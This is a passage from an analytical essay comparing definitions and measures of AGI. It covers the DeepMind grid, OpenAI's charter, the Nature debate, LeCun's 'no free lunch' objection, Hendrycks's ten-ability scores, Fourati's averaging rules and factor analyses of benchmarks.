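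The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. On solving differential equations, the grid would compare a system only with people who can solve them, while the later framework would compare it mostly with people who can't. "Better than the median person" would therefore be a much weaker claim under the later framework.

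The grid can count a group of people as one general system. Its example of a general system without AI is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where many people do small jobs, and no single worker there has to be able to do them all. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the system works inside and users never use the model without them. They concede that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

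### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". (Goldfeder and colleagues credit this definition in a table to Morris and colleagues, who only quote it.) Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on results, which could be measured in money. They object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that legal or ethical barriers could keep a machine from earning anything at a job it is capable of doing. Replacing human labour on this scale corresponds most closely to the Exceptional level in their grid.

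"Most" work could be measured by number of occupations or by wages. If machines outperformed people in 70 of 100 occupations, but those occupations paid only 40% of all wages, they would meet the definition by the first measure but not the second. Once machines do a job cheaply, the job may also account for a smaller share of the economy, so machines could succeed at more and more work without getting closer to "most" of its value. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the list of work and its prices in advance. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that the company didn't have physical work in mind.

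The charter's wording doesn't require a single system. "Systems" could mean a type of system, each copy of which can do most work, or a thousand specialized systems that together cover most work. "Highly autonomous" is more restrictive, since it rules out a system that needs a person to start and check every step.

The same evidence can support different verdicts on AGI, depending on the definition. Aguilera Briones used several families of definition, and evidence from 2024 and 2025, to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind grid, Chollet's approach and a psychometric definition based on tests of human abilities. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers.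 He did the scoring alone, so another judge might differ on details.

### Level and breadth

As Musser pointed out, calculators and early language models show that level and breadth are separate. He quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that people now confuse generality with a high level of intelligence. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the key property, generality, "has already been achieved". They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program.

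Agüera y Arcas argues that language models are not narrow, even though they are trained on one task, as chess engines are. He says predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess, but he says that a language model has no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that what one can ask it for is open-ended.

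He is right that the two dimensions are distinct, but breadth still has to be measured at some level of performance. A model that attempts 100 kinds of task and reaches expert level on 10 is broad if any sensible attempt counts and narrow if only expert work does. Morris and colleagues answer the 2023 essay in roughly this way. They agree that generality is crucial but don't think a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably has enough of it. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, also in Musser's article, sets a different condition. He thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet, which is close to Chollet's complaint about skill gained through vast amounts of training data.

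Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so placing it at one point on a single scale of intelligence, below or above humans, would be misleading.

### Whether behaviour is enough

In 2026 the journal Nature published an argument by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They say it would be unfair to demand perfection or mastery of every subject from a machine, since individual people are generally intelligent without either. They also say that we don't look inside other people's heads to decide whether they are intelligent, but "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving"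 (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

They then consider three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, as summarised by Johnson for the University of California. At the lowest tier, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. At the superhuman tier, a system makes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human reaches it.

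Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in the same journal and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which makes three main points. First, the term AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and the claim that it has arrived depends on weakening that meaning. Second, success on benchmarks doesn't show such competence, because developers train their systems on the tests or on something very similar. Third, similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. For example, pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they haven't seen before, without being able to reason about people.

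The critics have good grounds for objecting to the Turing test, which asks whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so the judges must have been responding to something other than humanity, and probably other than intelligence. The same system also has to reach all the tiers, but the 73% result is for GPT-4.5, while the claim about expert work is about leading models in general.

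The appeal to fairness is weaker than it seems. Tim Maudlin argues in a comment on the Daily Nous page that the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. We know that other people work much as we do, so if a stranger solves an olympiad problem, we can safely assume that she could also plan a journey or notice that a question makes no sense. These abilities may not go together in machines. Chollet makes the same point about chess, and it doesn't depend on prejudice against machines. A machine therefore needs to pass more tests than a person before we draw the same conclusion, because passing one test is weaker evidence that it would pass the others.

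Maudlin's more radical objection is that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is a strong argument about the meaning of "intelligence" but a weaker one against a claim about ability. If the table gave the right answer to every question, including questions nobody had thought of when it was built, it could do the tasks, and an employer or a regulator would have to treat it as able to do them. A small table that covered only the test questions would fail on new ones, just as the blind A, B, A, B program would.

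Quattrociocchi and colleagues weaken their case for judging the inner process by citing Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard. Legg and Hutter wrote that they did not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments. They relied on that range to rule out tricks. The critics' best evidence about process is also evidence about behaviour. In one comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people held back. Models express their confidence, so a test that scored it would have detected the difference. The ratings may have been too coarse a test, in which case the comparison doesn't show that behaviour is unable to show whether a system is intelligent.

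Some of the reply's other evidence is out of date. It claims that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of most jobs, but the workplace studies it cites date from 2023, several generations of models ago. The suggestion that high scores come from training on familiar material was reasonable in March 2026, when leading models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with its own memory features. Training on the answers also can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, because there was no answer to train on. A large team of agents produced that proof under human direction, but it arguably still reaches Chen and his co-authors' third tier, which they had said was not required.

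The economic evidence is still current, but it bears on a different question. The reply cites an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. It is too early to check that forecast. The reply also cites a finding that only a minority of companies get meaningful returns from AI. Both figures depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology and how well they use it, which is why Morris and colleagues keep deployment out of their definition. The reply's medical example is more relevant. In it, models stayed accurate with key information missing but became unstable after small changes to the task. The example comes from 2025, so someone would have to repeat the tests on current models before using the result as evidence against them.

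The remaining part of the reply is the demand for flexibility, where the two sides use different definitions. Critics often object that language models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This answer is sound under any definition based on doing tasks, but it concedes the critics' point under Chollet's definition, by which the quicker learner is more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues add that many current systems learn only during training or within the material they are given, whereas a robust system should be able to pick up new skills and retain them.

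Daniel Story, another Daily Nous commenter, noticed that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence in Nature by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The difference matters most for autonomy. Chen and his co-authors say that a machine could be intelligent like the Oracle of Delphi, which answers accurately but only when asked. Such a machine might well be generally intelligent in their sense, but it would not be the "highly autonomous" system that OpenAI's charter describes.

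## The objection that no intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI treat people as the example of a general intelligence. Yann LeCun thinks this is a mistake, because people aren't general and nothing else could be either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He also co-wrote Goldfeder and colleagues' paper classifying definitions of AGI. The paper's larger argument is that the field should stop aiming for generality.

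### People as specialists

The argument starts with evolution. Our ancestors needed to move around, handle objects and make sense of what they saw, so these things come easily to us, however much computation they take. Chess feels harder than walking but turned out to be much easier for computers, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox.

The next step in the objection is that people don't notice how specialised they are. LeCun says in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that this is because we can only imagine problems we can understand. Goldfeder and colleagues say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

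Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is far better than other people, but programs that aren't especially hard to write can beat him easily, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards. "Chess. We suck," LeCun said on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He explained that people lack the speed and memory to search the possible sequences of moves.

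The paper rejects both remaining kinds of definition. If AGI means matching people, it is a specialised intelligence, so "general" is the wrong word. If it means being able to do anything computable, the word fits, but nobody can build such a system.

The evidence shows that human abilities are uneven, but not that people are "completely incapable of performing tasks outside this narrow range", as the paper puts it. Nobody evolved to read, do calculus or fly an aircraft, yet people learn all three. The paper acknowledges in its next sentence that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. Chess is also an odd example of a blind spot, since people invented the game, know how badly they play it, and built the machines that beat them. A real blind spot would be a problem that people couldn't state, so it is hard to see how anyone could give an example.

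### What the "no free lunch" theorem rules out

The claim that nothing could be truly general relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, the best-known of which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 functions that answer yes or no to a pair of bits, because there are four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) and two possible answers to each. A learner sees one function's answers to the first three inputs and has to predict its answer to 11.

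Suppose the answers are no for 00, yes for 01 and yes for 10. Two of the 16 functions fit. One gives yes if at least one bit is 1, so its answer for 11 is yes. The other gives yes only if exactly one bit is 1, so its answer for 11 is no. Whatever the learner predicts for 11, it will be right for one function and wrong for the other. The same is true for all eight possible sets of three answers, because each fits exactly two functions, which give different answers for 11. Averaged over the 16 functions, every learner is therefore right half the time.

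The result changes if some functions are more likely than others. Six of the 16 functions are simple, meaning they depend on at most one bit. One is always yes, one is always no, and each of the other four depends on only the first bit or only the second. The table shows how often four learners are right about the input 11.

| How the learner predicts | All 16 functions | The 6 simple ones | The other 10 |
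|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Repeats the commonest answer so far | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Follows a simple function if one fits, otherwise says yes | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Says the opposite of the previous learner | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In a world that contained only the six simple functions, the third learner would always be right. The single assumption that the function is simple would be enough for all six tasks, so the learner wouldn't need to be told in advance which function it faced.

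Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that giving every function equal weight means assuming that examples tell us nothing about new cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Wolpert himself wrote that he wasn't claiming all learning algorithms are equally good in practice.

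A weaker result holds without the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say roughly that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the table, the third learner fails on the function that outputs yes only for 11, while the learner that always says yes gets it right. So no learner can be the best at everything, but one could still be good at everything people care about if those tasks share enough structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that general learning needs only the assumption that the world has some structure, not that it has a particular kind. Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection in 2007 by pointing out that their measure gives more weight to simple environments. They allowed that some other theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent can be, but they knew of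 none.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems seem to share structure. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then trained neural networks of a type designed for vision on them. The networks learned the data even though the tables had no spatial pattern to use, and a mathematical guarantee based on how simple the trained networks were accounted for most of their accuracy on new data. The experiment is good evidence against the view that the theorem requires a separate learner for each field, but it doesn't show that a vision network predicts delays as well as a program designed for tables.

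Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This doesn't follow from the theorem. It assumes that work on one task doesn't help with another, which is false where tasks share structure. The system also doesn't have to divide its energy equally. It could use half on the simplest task, a quarter on the next, and so on, much as Legg and Hutter weight their environments. Tasks far down the list would get very little energy, but with that weighting they would also have very little effect on the system's score. Legg and Hutter's scale has no pass mark, so an agent can score below the maximum without failing.

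### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of "no free lunch", that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

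Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two ideas, because they think people are neither general in Hassabis's sense nor universal. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

In chess, a person can do far more in principle than in practice. Kasparov would have needed about two years without sleep to examine as many positions as Deep Blue examined in one second. He could do it with enough time and paper, as Hassabis says, but no chess player will ever have that much time.

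Hassabis's argument also doesn't justify the step from running a program to learning one. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but finding the right program from examples is harder. In the two-bit example, a learner that has seen three of the four answers can't work out which of the two remaining functions is the right one, however much time or memory it has. Seeing the fourth answer would settle it, which is presumably why Hassabis includes data in his list, but the learner would then have no answers left to predict.

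The authors' "tiny fraction" of problems that people can handle may include most of the problems that anyone wants to solve. There are 16 yes/no functions of two bits, 256 of three, and 2¹⁰²⁴ of ten, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a minute share of them, but almost all of them are lists of answers with no pattern. By a standard result that Goldblum and colleagues cite, fewer than one in 500,000 of the ten-bit functions can be described in a way that saves even 20 bits on writing out all 1,024 answers. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun similarly says that any measure of complexity will class almost everything as random.

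The two sides are also judging different units. Carlsen plays chess alone and without tools, whereas thousands of people created the 747, using tools and knowledge that others had built up over centuries. Carlsen would no longer be bad at chess if he could use a computer. Human intelligence looks narrow in the chess example and broad in the 747 example because only the second includes tools and the work of many people.

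### How much of the dispute is about the word

LeCun told Manyika that there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he also said, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). LeCun therefore expects what Hassabis calls AGI, but would call it human-level AI. They also agree that computers are better than people at chess and that a finite system can't be the best at everything.

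LeCun and Hassabis do disagree about some facts. One is whether a brain or an AI model with unlimited resources could learn anything computable, which nobody can test directly. Another is how to build human-level AI. This second disagreement matters more in practice, and it does not depend on what "general" means. In January 2026 LeCun said that large language models would never reach human-level AI, while Hassabis thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough and gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade.

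The paper's case against existing definitions is mostly about the word "general". Four of the seven entries in its table fail because they call something general that isn't. (OpenAI's definition appears twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.) If those four had used the term "human-level AI" instead, this objection wouldn't apply. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this complaint and answer that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field, because aiming to match people could lead researchers to neglect useful tasks that people can't do. That is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it doesn't show that a claim that AI has matched people is false.

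In ordinary English, "general" seldom means "total". A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, and Goertzel doesn't expect an AGI to be totally general. LeCun's objection therefore refutes only the claim that some system can do literally anything. A claim of broad, roughly human-level ability is compatible with the objection, but human ability has gaps, and anyone making that claim still has to say which tasks it covers.

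### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks humans can't do. SAI is measured by how quickly the system acquires new skills, and the system doesn't have to be good at all these tasks from the start. Goldfeder and colleagues say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they refuse to call such a system general and reject his advice to test machines against people.

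Speed alone is a poor measure of what they define. Suppose one system can learn only ten tasks, each in a day, while another can learn a thousand, each in two days. The first is faster, but the second is much closer to being able to adapt to anything. Combining speed with breadth requires a list of tasks and some way to weight them. For tasks outside the human range, the list depends on "utility", which they admit they haven't defined precisely. They fault OpenAI's definition for needing an ever-growing set of tests, but measuring how fast a system adapts also requires giving it tasks to adapt to.

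The paper gives several reasons for thinking that SAI favours specialisation. In biology, an organism with traits for many environments rarely has the best combination for any one of them. In machine learning, training a model on one task can make it worse at another when the two compete for the same capacity. Planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, but an agent that faces only a narrow range of them can take shortcuts that a broader agent can't. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry, and its main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

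These reasons to expect trade-offs don't show that the specialists have to be separate systems. Some large models send each input to a small part of the network that suits it. The paper treats this as a concession to specialisation, but it is equally a way for one system to contain many specialists. The paper also says that a system that folded both proteins and laundry might match the protein specialist if it specialised internally. Engineers can also copy a broadly trained model and train each copy for a different job, which can't be done with organisms. LeCun hopes researchers will be able to do something similar in science, by training a generic model on data from many sources and then adjusting it for a particular experiment.

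The paper also argues that SAI points towards self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and towards world models, which predict the consequences of actions. LeCun has a commercial interest in world models. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in 2026 to build them, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Hassabis also has a commercial interest, because he runs a company that is trying to build AGI. The definition of SAI doesn't favour either man's approach, since the paper says that SAI requires no particular architecture and that self-supervised learning also produced the GPT models.

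SAI is also general if "general" refers to what a system can learn. It covers everything people can do and more, and its standard is still to outperform people. The "no free lunch" theorem is about learners, so it applies to SAI at least as directly as to AGI. The definition of SAI avoids the theorem by leaving out useless tasks, but a definition of AGI that covers only human tasks can avoid it in much the same way.

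The one real difference is that SAI requires a system to be able to learn each task, but not to be able to do all the tasks at once. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* made this distinction by writing that people can learn "anything not everything". A system that forgot how to play chess whenever it learned to translate contracts could still qualify as SAI, but it would fail a definition of AGI that required both skills at the same time. Its owner could still have both skills available by running two copies and teaching one chess and the other translation. Each copy would then be a specialist, although both were copies of a general learner.

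## Scoring a single system across many abilities

An AI system can solve university mathematics and still forget what a user told it the day before. Anyone who wants a single figure for how close such a system is to AGI has to decide how much its strengths should offset its weaknesses. That decision can affect the figure more than the test results do. Different ways of averaging the same ten scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 give 58%, 16% and almost 0%.

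### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human cognition, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. The model is a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and narrow ones, such as recalling a list of words, at the bottom. The paper adapts ten of the broad abilities and gives each 10 points out of 100.

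| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
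| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work uses that figure. The extra point was probably in working memory.

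Each ability divides into smaller parts. Reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but let evaluators choose the best tests available, so two careful evaluators could arrive at different totals.

A score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered every ability on the list, which most graduates could not do. The tasks include repeating a rhythm and watching for matches in a stream of pictures and sounds at the same time. A score of 57% therefore does not mean "57% as capable as a graduate". Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a system earns nothing extra for being superhuman at mathematics.

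These figures are out of date, and we can learn very little about current systems from them, including the 57%. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no scores of this kind seem to exist for later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's results as its "frontier-model scores" in September 2026, when GPT-5 was more than a year old.

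Human tests may also measure something different when given to machines. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three well-known human tests for ten AI models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In one test, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. People find it hard to remember which boxes they have opened. The models keep no memory between turns, so the researchers gave them a full list of past moves. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a list and 0.98 with it, while several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even though they had the list. A low score for "working memory" may therefore result from forgetting in a person, but from failing to use available information in a machine.

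Results can also depend on how researchers set up a test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for adaptation, which they illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule for matching cards changes without warning. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that models did better on card sorting than on the study's other two tests. Adaptation is worth only one point in a hundred, so this hardly affects the plain total, but it matters a great deal under some other ways of combining the scores.

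### Four ways to average the same scores

Hendrycks and colleagues simply add the ten scores, which is the same as taking their ordinary average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strengths hide weaknesses. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and writing offset its total lack of long-term memory storage. He proposes a family of averages in which one number, *p*, controls how much offsetting takes place:

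M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores' product. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/s over all the scores. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which equals the area under the curve over that range divided by 2.

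A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, and makes the harmonic mean impossible to calculate because it requires dividing by each score. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with one millionth.

The ten scores behind GPT-5's older total of 58% are, as fractions, 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.8, so the arithmetic mean is 58%. The geometric and harmonic means are calculated with one millionth in place of the zero. For the geometric mean, the other nine scores multiply to 0.009072. Multiplying that by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. For the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of one millionth is a million and the reciprocals of the other nine scores add up to about 16.5, so the result is 10 ÷ 1,000,016.5, or 0.001%.

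The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 1% in place of the zero.

| Rule | What it assumes about compensation | Zero becomes one millionth | Zero becomes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A point gained on one ability cancels a point lost on another | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | Doubling one score cancels halving another | 16% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | High scores can do little to offset a very low one | 0% | 9% |
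| Area under the curve | A blend of all the rules from harmonic to arithmetic | 24% | 36% |

GPT-5's geometric mean changes from 16% to 39% between the last two columns only because a different number stands in for zero. Each tenfold cut in that number lowers the mean by about a fifth, and there is no natural place to stop. One billionth would give 8%. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati's main text uses a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of 0.000001 would give 10%. The published 16% matches the scale from 0 to 1 in his appendix.

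Fourati says the floor can represent the smallest competence a test could detect. If so, a floor of one millionth is much too low. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten and describe the memory scores of current models as "near 0%", so a zero in their table could stand for an ability worth a few per cent. A floor of 1% is easier to defend, though it is also a guess. A floor of 5% would be about as reasonable and would raise the geometric mean to 46%.

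Fourati illustrates his measure by imagining a later model with the same scores as GPT-5 except for 30% in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. But 23 of those 39 points would come from raising the memory score from one millionth to 1%, an improvement that no user would notice.

He also offers outside evidence for the 24%. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles from ARC Prize, and 24% is closer to that than 58% is. This is weak support, because the percentage on a puzzle benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and there is no reason for it to match an average of ten abilities. Also, with a floor of 1%, the area under the curve would be 36%, twice the best of those results.

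The same sensitivity appears inside each ability. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's reasoning score from its parts using a weighted geometric mean, it fell from 70% to 19% because of a single zero, for adaptation. If GPT-5 had earned that one point, the score would have been 76%. Other researchers found that models are fairly good at card sorting, the task used to test adaptation. A rule under which one such item can move the score from 19% to 76% is too fragile to use on scores like these.

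### How much a strength should make up for

Fourati is right that the ordinary average can mislead, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Such a system, with full marks on the other nine abilities, would score 25% on Fourati's geometric mean and about zero on the harmonic mean. An employer who wanted it to run a three-month project might think 90% far too generous, but someone who wanted a letter translated would find 25% absurd, because the amnesia wouldn't affect the translation.

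The right amount of compensation depends on how tasks draw on abilities. If every task needed one ability, and tasks were spread evenly over the ten, the ordinary average would be a fair estimate of how much of the work the system could do. If most tasks need several abilities together, a severe weakness in one lowers performance on tasks the system could otherwise do well, and the average is too high. Fourati points out that human reasoning depends on working memory and that learning depends on durable long-term memory. This is a good argument for some penalty, but not for any particular value of *p*, and we can't assume that abilities depend on one another in the same way in a machine.

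Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. Users paste whole projects into a model's input because it can't store what it learned last week, and they attach search tools because it recalls facts unreliably. In their view this creates an illusion of generality. Whether it is an illusion depends on whether we are judging the model's weights or the whole product. Notes kept by the surrounding software shouldn't count as an ability of the weights, but a product that keeps notes and correctly recalls the address a user mentioned this morning has done one of the tasks on their own list. Their better objection is that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working for jobs that build up weeks of context. A test that lasted several weeks would reveal that failure without anyone having to decide what counts as real memory.

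Under this definition, a system reaches AGI only when it scores 100% on all ten abilities, and GPT-5 did so on two. This holds for every one of the averaging rules, because no ability can score above 100% to offset a lower score elsewhere. The rules give different measures of how far a system is from AGI, so a claim such as "more than halfway to AGI" depends on which rule is used.

### One factor behind many human tests

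Adding up ten scores treats the abilities as separate, but psychologists have long asked whether they are. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how the finding has held up across many kinds of test and many populations. Spearman proposed that a single quantity underlies all the scores, and he called it *g*, for general intelligence.

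The usual way to measure the pattern is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance, meaning the differences between test-takers. With ten tests, this first component would account for 100% of the variance if every test ranked people in the same order with the same gaps between them, and about 10% if the tests were uncorrelated. For human tests, the figure is typically between 40% and 60%. Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each, and psychologists call the main shared dimension the general factor.

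There are at least three explanations of why the factor exists.

Spearman believed in one underlying cause, a kind of mental energy that people use on every test. Others have since suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain as the cause.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no such cause is necessary. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and every test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). With ten such tests, the first component would account for 55% of the variance, well inside the range for real human tests. Yet no ability in this imaginary mind is general, because each one affects only about half the tests.

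Han van der Maas and his colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops. A larger vocabulary, for example, might help a child follow an argument, and following arguments might teach the child new words. The correlations between abilities would then result from development rather than from something present from the start.

All three accounts predict that test scores rise and fall together, so we cannot use the size of the general factor to decide which is right. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the general factor as something in the head that causes the scores. Researchers who find the regularity in AI models can easily mistake it for an underlying cause.

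### The same analysis on AI models

Researchers apply these methods to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They have not agreed on the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2023 study of 29 models found several factors, while David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in 2024. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the 2023 study to Burnell and others and lists its factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

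Later studies mostly found a large general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a factor analysis before running their own tests on models, and Krakauer analysed major releases from six companies. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the newest and by far the largest study, used a public leaderboard of open models, which anyone can download.

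| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | Tasks from one collection, HELM | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | One main factor, 66% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component, about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |
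| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor plus one for each benchmark |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some come from component analysis and others from factor analysis, and a high percentage is easier to get with few tests. In the first section's invented table of a chess engine, a protein model and a translation model, each system passed one test and failed the other two. The correlation between any two of those tests is −0.5, the opposite of what a general factor would produce, yet the first component accounts for 50% of the variance. If there is a general factor, all the tests count positively towards the first component. They do in Epoch AI's analysis, so its 50% across many benchmarks is stronger evidence of a general factor than 50% across three tests.

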